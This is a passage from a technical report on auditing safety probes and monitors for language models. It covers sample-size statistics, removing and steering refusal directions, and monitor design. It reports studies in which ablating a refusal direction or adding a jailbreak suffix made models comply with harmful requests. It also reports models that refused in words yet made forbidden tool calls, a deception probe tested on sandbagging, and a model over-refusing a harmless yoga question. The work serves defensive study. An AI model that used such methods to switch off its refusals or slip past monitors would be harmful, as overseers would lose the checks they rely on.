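All these calculations count independent requests. If the auditor sends 100 harmful requests in ten versions of a wrapper, she gets 1,000 responses but has only 100 independent requests, because if the model refuses a request in one version, it will probably refuse it in most of the others.

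Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add the covariances between responses in the same group. On MGSM, a benchmark of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so its 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, the ratio was 3.05.

For planning, a simpler formula is often good enough:

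effective number = total responses / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the number of responses per request and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 1,000 responses, *k* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the effective number is about 180.

The correction can matter even more for compliance cases. If 50 of them come from ten requests in five wrapper versions each, the AUROC may depend on whether those ten requests happened to have low scores. The auditor should report the number of distinct requests and resample whole requests in the bootstrap. If the analysis includes both a harmful request and its benign partner, she should resample them together.

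Repeated responses to the same prompt reduce only the noise from sampling responses. If every request has the same 2% chance of getting an answer, eight responses to each of 100 requests measure the refusal rate as precisely as one response to each of 800. But if the model always answers two of the 100 requests and always refuses the other 98, the extra responses don't make the estimate more precise.

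Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's responses, just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, which resampling can't reduce.

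### Choosing the layer on separate data

Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the AUROC. Suppose a probe's scores have no relationship with compliance at any layer, and the auditor tries ten layers whose errors are independent. The best of the ten would have an AUROC of about 0.70 on average with 5 compliance cases and 95 refusals, and about 0.59 with 50 of each. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so testing all 32 layers of a model inflates the AUROC less than 32 independent attempts would, but the bias is still large when compliance cases are scarce.

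Choosing the layer on separate requests removes this bias, but if the auditor uses compliance to choose it, she has to split her few compliance cases between choosing the layer and testing the probe. She can instead use a separate set of ordinary prompts to choose the layer that best separates harmful from benign requests, which leaves all her compliance cases for the test. The same applies to choosing the token and choosing between several probes.

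### Claims about formats in general

Testing a thousand prompts in one format gives a precise result for that format but doesn't show how much results vary between formats. The sample size for a claim about formats in general is therefore the number of formats tested.

Suppose the drop in a probe's AUROC varies between formats with a standard deviation of 0.08. Even with unlimited prompts per format, the average drop over five formats has a 95% interval of about ±0.10. With 20 formats, the interval narrows to about ±0.04.

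The exact version of the rule of three also applies to formats. If refusal transfers in all five formats an auditor tests, it could still fail in as many as 45% of similar formats. This limit falls to 26% after 10 successes and 14% after 20. Reaching 5% takes 59 formats without a failure.

These limits assume that the formats are a random sample of the family she wants to describe, which is rarely true. Ten rewordings of one wrapper are a reasonable sample of rewordings, but they don't represent tool schemas or translations. She can make a more defensible claim by first defining the family, such as English sentences that announce an encoding, and then sampling wrappers from it without looking at their results.

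When researchers compare several formats or models, the results will differ somewhat by chance. Zhang and colleagues' four models differed by eight percentage points in how often they refused encoded harmful requests. The researchers simulated four identical models to see how often chance would produce a spread that large. It did so in 12% of simulations that treated the models' prompts as unrelated, but in only 3% of those that accounted for all four models answering the same 100 prompts. A comparison between formats should use the second kind of simulation when the requests are the same.

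### Planning table

The figures below assume one-sided 5% tests, 80% power where applicable, independent requests and correct labels. If responses are clustered, the auditor should multiply the total by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. If she wants a conclusion about each wrapper, she needs the listed number of compliance cases for each one.

| Claim | What to count | Test | Approximate minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
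| The model complies with under 1% of harmful requests | Harmful prompts | Rule of three | 300, with no compliance cases |
| Refusal fell by less than 5 points from 98% | Harmful prompts | Non-inferiority | 145 per format |
| Refusal fell by less than 2 points from 98% | Harmful prompts | Non-inferiority | 680 per format, fewer if paired |
| The harm gap fell by less than 5 points | Harmful and benign prompts | Non-inferiority | 330 of each per format |
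| The score gap fell, by 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 | Requests used in both formats | Paired difference | 110 harmful and 110 benign |
| The probe's AUROC for harm fell from 0.90 to 0.80 | Harmful and benign prompts | Difference between AUROCs | 110 of each per format, fewer if paired |
| The probe predicts compliance at all, with a true AUROC of 0.75 | Compliance cases | AUROC against 0.5 | 10, with about 90 refusals |
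| The probe's AUROC for compliance is within about 0.1 of the estimate | Compliance cases | Confidence interval | 50, with at least 50 refusals |
| The probe barely predicts compliance, with an AUROC below 0.60 | Compliance cases | Upper confidence limit | 50 with thousands of refusals, or 100 with 100 refusals |
| The probe predicts compliance less well in the new format, with AUROC down from 0.75 to 0.60 | Compliance cases | Difference between AUROCs | 40 per format with thousands of refusals, or 75 with 75 refusals |
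| Refusal transfers in at least 95% of formats of one kind | Formats | Rule of three | 59, with no failures |

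## Testing the explanation by changing activations

Suppose the auditor collects 50 compliance cases in the new format, and the probe separates them from the refused requests with an AUROC of 0.9. This is only a correlation, since blunt wording, for example, might raise the score and separately trigger refusal. Testing more prompts would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but wouldn't explain it. The four-cell comparison has the same limit because it also relies on observing activations without changing them.

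An intervention can test whether the model uses what the probe measures. The auditor runs the model on a prompt and changes the activation along the probe's direction at an intermediate layer. The later layers then compute a response from the changed activation. If refusals change and the right controls don't, refusal depends at least partly on that direction.

### Removing, adding and patching a direction

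Let *u* = *w* / ‖*w*‖ be the probe's direction scaled to length one. The projection *u* · *x* measures how far an activation *x* extends along *u*. All three interventions change the activation only along *u*.

Removing the direction, also called ablation, means computing the projection and subtracting that much of *u*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*) *u*

Adding the direction, or steering, moves every activation by the same amount *c*:

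*x*′ = *x* + *c* *u*

A common choice for *c* is the distance between the harmful and benign means along *u*. A negative *c* moves the activation towards the benign side.

Patching uses the matched prompt in the other format. The auditor first runs the request in plain chat and records its projection. She then runs the new-format version and overwrites the projection at the same layer and a comparable token, such as the last one:

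*x*′ = *x*_new + (*u* · *x*_plain − *u* · *x*_new) *u*

For example, take *u* = (0.6, 0.8), a new-format activation of (3, 1) and a plain-chat activation of (5, 5).

| Intervention | Resulting activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Remove the direction | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Add 2 units | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
| Patch in the plain-chat value | (5.64, 4.52) | 7 |

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) patches several directions at once. If the rows of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular unit directions, the formula becomes *x*′ = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) *x*_new + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *x*_plain.

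Removing a direction from the activations sets their projection onto it to zero, which may be an unusual value. If benign activations average 10 along the direction and harmful ones 18, zero is far from both. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that removal made one model produce nonsense. Setting the projection to the benign mean is usually a less disruptive test.

### The refusal direction and its successors

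The idea of a refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They used separate prompts to choose the candidate direction that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, with little other change.

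Removing the chosen direction at all layers and tokens made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, while adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

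Arditi and colleagues chose their direction for its effect on refusal, whereas most people choose a safety probe for its accuracy, so their result doesn't automatically apply to a probe. The effect of removing the direction can also depend on the prompt format. After removal, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B did so for 79.2% with its default system prompt and 74.8% without it.

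In another experiment, the researchers appended a jailbreak suffix to 128 harmful requests on Qwen 1.8B. The activation along the refusal direction fell to about its level on harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop. They tested only one jailbreak suffix on one model, but the random suffixes are a good control for auditors to copy.

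Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal in steering experiments, which gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

Later work also found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed 11 of them, for categories such as hate speech, incomplete requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between any two was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them made models refuse nearly everything, harmful or benign. Removing them gave more varied results. On Gemma 2 9B, removing a single category's direction reversed between 0% and 14% of refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories reversed 81%.

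Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimising their effect on refusal. They found cones in activation space in which every direction could control refusal. They also showed that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because intervening on one can change the model's activity along another in later layers. A small cosine similarity between the auditor's probe and a published refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that refusal doesn't depend on the probe's direction.

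### What the explanations predict

The auditor's model still refuses 98% of harmful requests in the new format, so restoring the probe score to its plain-chat level could barely raise the refusal rate. She can learn more by pushing the activations towards the benign side and recording how far she has to push before the model stops refusing.

The table uses the earlier single-score example, where the refusal threshold is −2 and harmful requests score +3 on average in plain chat and +1 in the new format. Each figure is the share of harmful requests refused.

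| Amount subtracted | Plain chat | New format, harm signal weaker | New format, probe scores only shifted | New format, refusal depends on something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | 91% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% | 50% | 98% |

The columns are nearly indistinguishable without an intervention, but after a push of 3 they differ by far more than the noise in 100 prompts. If the harm signal is weaker in the new format, the model stops refusing after a smaller push than in the original format. If the format only shifts the probe scores without affecting refusal, the same push has the same effect in both formats.

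The next table extends this to all six explanations. The last column uses a direction refitted on the new format, at the token and layer where it works best.

| Explanation | Push along old direction, plain chat | Push along old direction, new format | Push along refitted direction, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Little effect | Little effect | Refusal falls |
| Shifted scores | Refusal falls | Falls after about the same push | Much like the old direction |
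| Signal elsewhere | Refusal falls | Little effect | Refusal falls |
| Weaker harm signal | Refusal falls | Falls after a smaller push | Falls after a smaller push |
| Separate refusal quantity | Little effect, unless only the new format uses the separate quantity | Little effect | Little effect |
| Refusal of the format | Refusal falls | Little effect | Little effect |

The last two explanations look alike in the new format, but refusals of benign requests distinguish them. The predictions also assume that the refitted direction measures harm. If it measures refusal instead, pushing activations along it will lower refusal under almost any explanation.

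### An experiment with tool calls

The most relevant published intervention study is *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts in matched triples covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each triple presents the same harmful or benign request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Half of the triples, 384 per model, are harmful.

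The tools could, for example, place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a grade. Twenty fixed rules checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools, depending on the model.

The main measure is the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe tool call, counting only requests that the model had refused in chat. It was 10% to 52% with normal prompting.

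| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal, normal | Unsafe call after chat refusal, pressure | AUROC for predicting unsafe calls | Unsafe calls reversed by patching | Reversed by making a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 0.81 | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 0.76 | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 0.86 | 13% | 3% |
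| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 0.77 | 34% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 0.79 | 90% | 3% |

With normal prompting, Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so the low rate doesn't show that it used tools safely. In some runs, Gemma refused in words and made the forbidden call in the same response, so counting refusals in the text would have missed these failures.

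To study the cause, Gupta and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction at the last token of the chat prompts. Like Pan and colleagues, they call it a refusal direction, though they built it from harmful and benign requests. Its cosine similarity with a direction separating refused from answered harmful requests was 0.69 to 0.86, so the two directions are substantially similar but not identical.

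For harmful requests, the average activation along this direction fell in the tool format in four of the five models (all but Llama). Lower activation predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. The drop was measured on harmful requests, so a general shift in scores could explain part of it.

The researchers then patched each tool prompt's projection to its value in the matched chat prompt. This reversed 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the models stopped calling a tool. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

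Gemma's 90% comes from only about 39 unsafe calls, nearly all of which disappeared without a safe call replacing them. Llama's activation had hardly fallen, so the patch had little to restore. Llama's rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29% in the main results but 61% in the patching experiment, which makes its 13% harder to interpret.

In this study, safe behaviour failed to carry over to the new format, which is the opposite of the auditor's result. The experiment supports a partial link between a weaker signal and unsafe behaviour, but it can't show why a model would keep refusing when the signal is weaker. The prompts mentioned tools only when tools were available, so the wording and the tools changed together. A condition that changed only the template would help separate their effects.

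### Random directions, benign prompts and output quality

Any large enough change to an activation can alter a model's behaviour, so an intervention needs controls. Gupta and colleagues removed several directions while the models responded to harmful chat requests. The table shows the percentage of requests refused. "Incoherent" means that at least a quarter of the responses were repetitive or not language.

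| Model | No change | Harm-based direction removed | Random direction removed | Average-activation direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 94% | 78% | Incoherent |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Command R 7B | 68% | 33% | 69% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | Incoherent | 68% | Incoherent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 62% | 69% | 34% |

Random directions changed refusal by at most 2 points, which makes the harm-based results look specific. But a random direction usually carries very little of an activation, so removing it may disturb the model too little for a fair comparison. The last column shows a tougher control, which removes the direction of the average activation. This direction isn't a contrast between harmful and benign requests, but removing it lowered Llama's refusals far more than removing the harm-based direction did.

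As a control, *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) also uses random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. When adding or patching, the auditor should move the activation as far along one of these directions as along the probe's. Gupta and colleagues used random controls only for removal, so their controls don't show whether Gemma's tool calls stopped because of the particular direction or because of the size of the change.

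Adding enough of the direction to Mistral's activations to prevent almost all unsafe tool calls also cut its tool use on benign requests from 51% to 5%. A smaller amount lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing benign tool use. The auditor should test several strengths and report the effects on harmful and benign requests together.

Output quality matters most when refusals fall, because a model that produces nonsense has neither refused nor complied. Arditi and colleagues also measured how much removing a direction changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and rejected directions that scored above a limit of 0.1. At the layers that Gupta and colleagues used, only Command R's direction met this limit. Qwen's scored 1.59 and Gemma's 11.34. Little can therefore be concluded from the rise in Qwen's refusals after removal, or from the similar rise in Gemma's after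 a correction that made its responses coherent.

### When removing a direction changes nothing

Suppose the auditor removes the old probe's direction in the new format and the model continues to refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests. Refusal could still depend on harm, and even on something the probe could detect.

Removing the probe's direction may leave the harm signal in place. Jiang illustrates this with a model that stores the same value twice, as (*y*, *y*), and a probe that measures only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), so the original probe fails but a refitted one works perfectly. If later layers use the second copy, behaviour doesn't change.

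Removing a difference-of-means direction would delete both copies, because that direction points equally along each coordinate. The removal makes the class means identical on the data used to compute the direction, but not necessarily in a new format. In the earlier rotation example, the harmful and benign means differed by (4, 0) in the old format and (4, 2.3) in the new one. Removing the old direction leaves a difference of 2.3 along the second coordinate. With a standard deviation of 2, a refitted probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.79.

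Jiang found the problem in small sequence models trained to track quantities such as the depth of nested brackets. After one probe direction was removed, a refitted probe almost always recovered the original probe's accuracy. A stricter test removes a direction, refits the probe and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting all of these directions together reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one of the tasks, removing only the first direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. These models and tasks are far from safety refusals, but refitting the probe is an equally easy check for the auditor.

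Other parts of the model can also compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model made another attention layer contribute more. This is especially likely to be a problem when a direction is removed at only one layer, because later layers can add it back.

The effect may also be too small to stop a refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) measures the probability that a response starts with a typical refusal word, using different words for each language. This probability can fall while every response is still a refusal, so it is useful when the refusal rate is near 100%. The auditor would have to identify the typical opening words for each format.

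High accuracy doesn't guarantee that removal will work, either. One independent set of experiments from 2026 tested directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on Llama 3 and Gemma 2. All the directions had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data, and adding or subtracting them changed behaviour. On Gemma 2, removing the logistic-regression direction reduced refusal, but removing the difference-of-means direction raised it by 3 points. For sycophancy on Llama 3, removal worked only with the difference-of-means direction. The experimenter proposed removal as a routine "necessity check" for safety probes. This would catch some misleading directions, but Jiang's results show that failing the check doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal.

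A probe can also combine parts that the model uses with parts it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B into features, using a network that rewrites activations as sums of learned directions. They ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

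If a new format weakened only the features specific to the probe, the probe's score would fall but the model's behaviour would barely change. This could happen with a safety probe even if removing its whole direction reduced refusal in plain chat.

Two results together would give the auditor much better evidence for a separate refusal quantity. The first is that removing the direction lowers refusal in plain chat, which would show that the method can work on this model. For the second, she should keep removing directions in the new format until refitted probes can no longer detect harm on held-out requests at any layer or token. If the model then still refuses harmful requests, answers benign ones and writes coherently, refusal probably depends on something that linear probes for harm don't measure.

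### Whether causal features transfer better

If a probe fails in new formats because it relies on features that the model doesn't use, choosing features by intervention should help. Huang and colleagues tested this by predicting whether a model, mainly Llama 3 8B Instruct, would answer correctly. They used five tasks and ten changes to the prompts, including translations, typos, reworded templates and distracting text.

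In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies within a given range. A probe at the last prompt token predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.955 on familiar prompts, but only 0.627 when the currency format changed. The model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%. This resembles the auditor's problem, since the probe lost most of its predictive value while the model's behaviour stayed nearly the same.

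The best alternative was a patching method called counterfactual simulation. The researchers used interventions to find where the model represents an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They then copied that part of the activation from a test prompt into several prompts that the model answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as they should. On the price task, this method's AUROC fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. It gave the best predictions in 8 of the 10 changed settings.

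These results favour causal features, but they concern correct answers, not refusals. The method also requires some knowledge of how the model solves the task, and its advantage was smaller when the researchers had only partial knowledge. Moving a probe to a causal location helped less, and such a probe reached 0.693 on the price task with the new currency format.

An auditor could run a similar test for refusal by taking projections from harmful and benign requests in the new format and inserting them into the activations for benign plain-chat prompts. If only the projections from harmful requests made the model refuse, activations in the new format would still contain a harm signal that can cause refusal, despite the lower probe scores.

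## Deciding what the probe can still be used for

The auditor's response to a weaker score should depend on why the score fell. A probe that fails in one format may still be worth running in the others.

| Diagnosis | What the checks found | Action | What the probe is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scores | AUROC and *d*′ unchanged, fewer flags | Reset the threshold on benign prompts in the new format | Its old job, once reset |
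| Signal at another token | The old probe ranks requests well elsewhere in the prompt | Change which tokens the probe reads, or how it combines them | Its old job, after a check for false alarms |
| Surface cues or a changed direction | A refitted probe clearly beats the old probe and the text-only baseline | Retrain on several formats | Monitoring the old formats; at most, a rough ranking in the new one |
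| Weaker harm signal | Refitted probes do worse at every layer and token | Send requests in this format to a text classifier | Monitoring the old formats only |
| Separate refusal quantity | The probe detects harm but doesn't predict compliance, and interventions agree | None, if detection is good enough | Detecting harm, but not predicting refusal |
| Refusal of the format | The model refuses benign requests too | Fix the over-refusal, and judge the probe by its own AUROC | Depends on that AUROC |

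If one threshold covers all traffic, resetting it to the −2 that works in case B would raise the false alarm rate in plain chat to about 2%. The auditor therefore needs a separate threshold for each format, and the system has to recognise each request's format. This is easy for tool schemas, which the developer supplies, but harder for text that a user has wrapped or encoded.

Retraining requires harmful and benign prompts in every format, as in Devbunova's paired training. Otherwise the probe may learn to treat the format as a sign of harm. The auditor should also keep at least one format out of the training data for testing, because good results on the formats she added are weak evidence that the probe will work on a new one.

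### Why steady refusal doesn't excuse a weak monitor

A monitor matters most when the model fails to refuse, but a probe with a high overall detection rate can still miss those requests. In the single-score example, the probe flags 75% of harmful requests when their mean score is +1. But the model answers only requests that score below −2, and the probe's threshold is 0, so the probe flags none of the answered ones. If refusal and the probe score were unrelated, the probe would catch about 75% of the answered requests. Karne's title, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, describes the same problem.

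Cunningham and colleagues avoid it by leaving refusals out of their robustness score. They tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to break the safeguards. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the monitor flagged nothing while the model was writing it. The auditor should likewise report a separate detection rate for cases where the model complied.

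A weak probe doesn't show that the model is unsafe. Some of Wang and colleagues' models, for example, could recognise harm that the probes missed. Refusals are more direct evidence than probe scores of how the model behaves on the requests tested. A lower score is still a good reason to test harder requests in the new format, because the model may be closer to complying there.

### Changing how a probe combines tokens

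Google DeepMind repaired a probe that failed on a format missing from its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with a large amount of code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

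The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts and counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table shows the error rates.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
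| Attention probe, switched to maximum scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because averaging dilutes a short request. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and the 899,900 tokens of code around them score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code alone. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens, so enough code can still outweigh the request.

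Taking the maximum removes the dilution but brings back the false alarms that Doda's maximum scores produced. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Distant code then can't dilute a request, and a single odd token has less influence.

The selected probe's training and threshold-setting data contained no long prompts, so this tested the probe on an unseen format. The 1.2% false-positive rate also comes from long prompts. The result probably overstates the probe's performance a little, because the researchers chose this probe after comparing test results.

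The new design did not make the probe robust in general. The probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design on long attacks, but took 22 times the resources. Most of those resources went to handling activations for up to a million tokens per prompt, so an auditor with ordinary-length prompts may need far fewer to retrain a probe.

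### Smoothing and weighting the token scores

Cunningham and colleagues' probe has to score every token as the model writes, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm.

The researchers made two changes. They first replaced each token's score *z*ₜ with the average over the latest 16 tokens, so that one unusual token can't trigger a flag by itself:

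*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They then weighted each token's contribution to the training error by

*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ) / Σⱼ e^(*z̄*ⱼ)

If the smoothed score is −4 in the harmless opening and +2 in the harmful part, each token in the harmful part gets about e⁶, or 400, times the weight of a token in the opening. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so training penalises it heavily.

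With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations from WildChat, each change reduced the attack success rate, and the two together worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the final probe, which used every layer of the model. The test attacks came from people whose exchanges weren't used in training, but the results aren't broken down by format, so they show robustness to new attackers rather than to any particular unseen format. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so its false-positive rate among scientists may be well above 0.1%.

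*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes such false alarms to a few high-scoring tokens, such as a sensitive biological term in a legitimate question. The paper's probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one suspicious phrase is usually not enough to trigger it. Training also penalises uneven scores on benign exchanges. At a 1% false-positive rate, these changes raised detection by a relative 35.55% over earlier probes that score text as it appears.

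They also tested probes fitted on the original models on text in a character-level cipher, which the probes had not seen. After fine-tuning had taught the models to use the cipher, the probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.989. Zhang and colleagues' probes did much worse with lookalike letters, but their models had not been fine-tuned to use those letters, and the topics and probes also differed. The cipher result is an AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the old threshold would still work.

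### Adding a classification instruction

Another option is to change what the model computes before the probe reads it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, the system adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input. The probe reads the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the reply to the user doesn't change. The probe must be trained on prompts that include the instruction.

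The experiment covered three models and 13 datasets, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Asking for the labels "malicious" and "benign" raised the mean AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well on this measure. The choice of labels mattered more for the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which the table gives as an average across the nine datasets that contain malicious inputs.

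| Model | No instruction | Labels "A" and "B" | Labels "malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |

On Llama, the meaningless labels improved AUROC but lowered detection at the strict threshold, so choosing an instruction by AUROC alone could make the deployed monitor worse. The averages also don't show failures on particular datasets. Even with the best labels, the Gemma probe caught only 4% of the attacks in one prompt-injection dataset.

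Part of the explanation on Gemma may be that the instruction makes different kinds of attack look more alike. The directions separating each source of attacks from benign prompts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.18 without an instruction and 0.90 with a classification instruction. Llama and Qwen showed little such change, because a direction computed from some sources already worked well on the others.

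The experiment used only single-turn chat prompts and didn't vary tool calls, tables or code, so it tested unseen datasets rather than unseen formats. The method might help with format changes that alter the end of the prompt, because the probe would always read the end of the same instruction, but the auditor would have to test this herself.

### Limiting the directions a probe can use

A probe with thousands of weights can fit quirks of its training data in many ways. Two methods limit the directions it can learn, although the experiments concern a model's deceptive or sycophantic responses rather than harmful requests.

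In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Probes trained on labelled examples from those datasets reached 0.936 and 0.869. The model's activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer well.

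To find better directions without using the new data, they computed the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most (the principal components). A language model compared the training examples at the two extremes of each component and rated how well the contrast would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

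Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the directions in advance. They had two small Llama models answer questions in roles such as a spin doctor or a fact-checker, averaged the activations for each role, and found the main directions along which the roles differed. They then reduced each response to three numbers, which a probe used instead of the full activation. This improved AUROC for most pairs of different training and test datasets, but sometimes lowered it when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Some test sets had only 22 to 40 items, so the results on those sets are imprecise.

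Neither study changed the format while keeping the content fixed, and neither gives a detection rate at a stated false-positive rate. An auditor could reasonably try their methods after a refitted probe has shown that the signal is present. A simpler method is to use the difference of class means, which separated safe and unsafe prompts better than fitted boundaries did on hard, unseen benchmarks in *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026).

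### Adding a second classifier

A probe that is too inaccurate to block requests may still be useful for choosing which ones to check further. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With under 10% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

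In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the final score for an escalated exchange weights the probe at 55% and the text classifier at 45%. The probe's predictions correlated less with a text classifier's predictions than two text classifiers' predictions did with each other. This helps explain why adding a probe improved detection more than adding another text classifier did.

But a second classifier can catch only the harmful requests that the probe forwards to it. Suppose the auditor's probe forwards the highest-scoring 5.5% of benign requests, roughly the escalation rate of Cunningham and colleagues' probe. In plain chat, it would also forward more than 99.9% of harmful requests. In case A, it would forward only 40%, and even a perfect second classifier would miss the other 60%. If the signal has weakened in one format, it is safer to send every request in that format straight to the text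 classifier.

### False alarms at realistic traffic

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Both numbers are assumptions. There are then 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 benign ones. If *h* is the harmful share of traffic, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*hD* / (*hD* + (1 − *h*)*F*)

The table applies this to the auditor's probe, assuming that all the traffic is in the format shown.

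| Format and threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, set for 1% false positives | 99.9% | 1% | 999 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Plain chat, set for 0.05% | 98% | 0.05% | 979 | 5,000 | 16% |
| Case A, old threshold of 0 | 75% | 25% | 748 | 2.5 million | 0.03% |
| Case A, set for 1% | 16% | 1% | 160 | 100,000 | 0.16% |
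| Case A, set for 0.05% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 25 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

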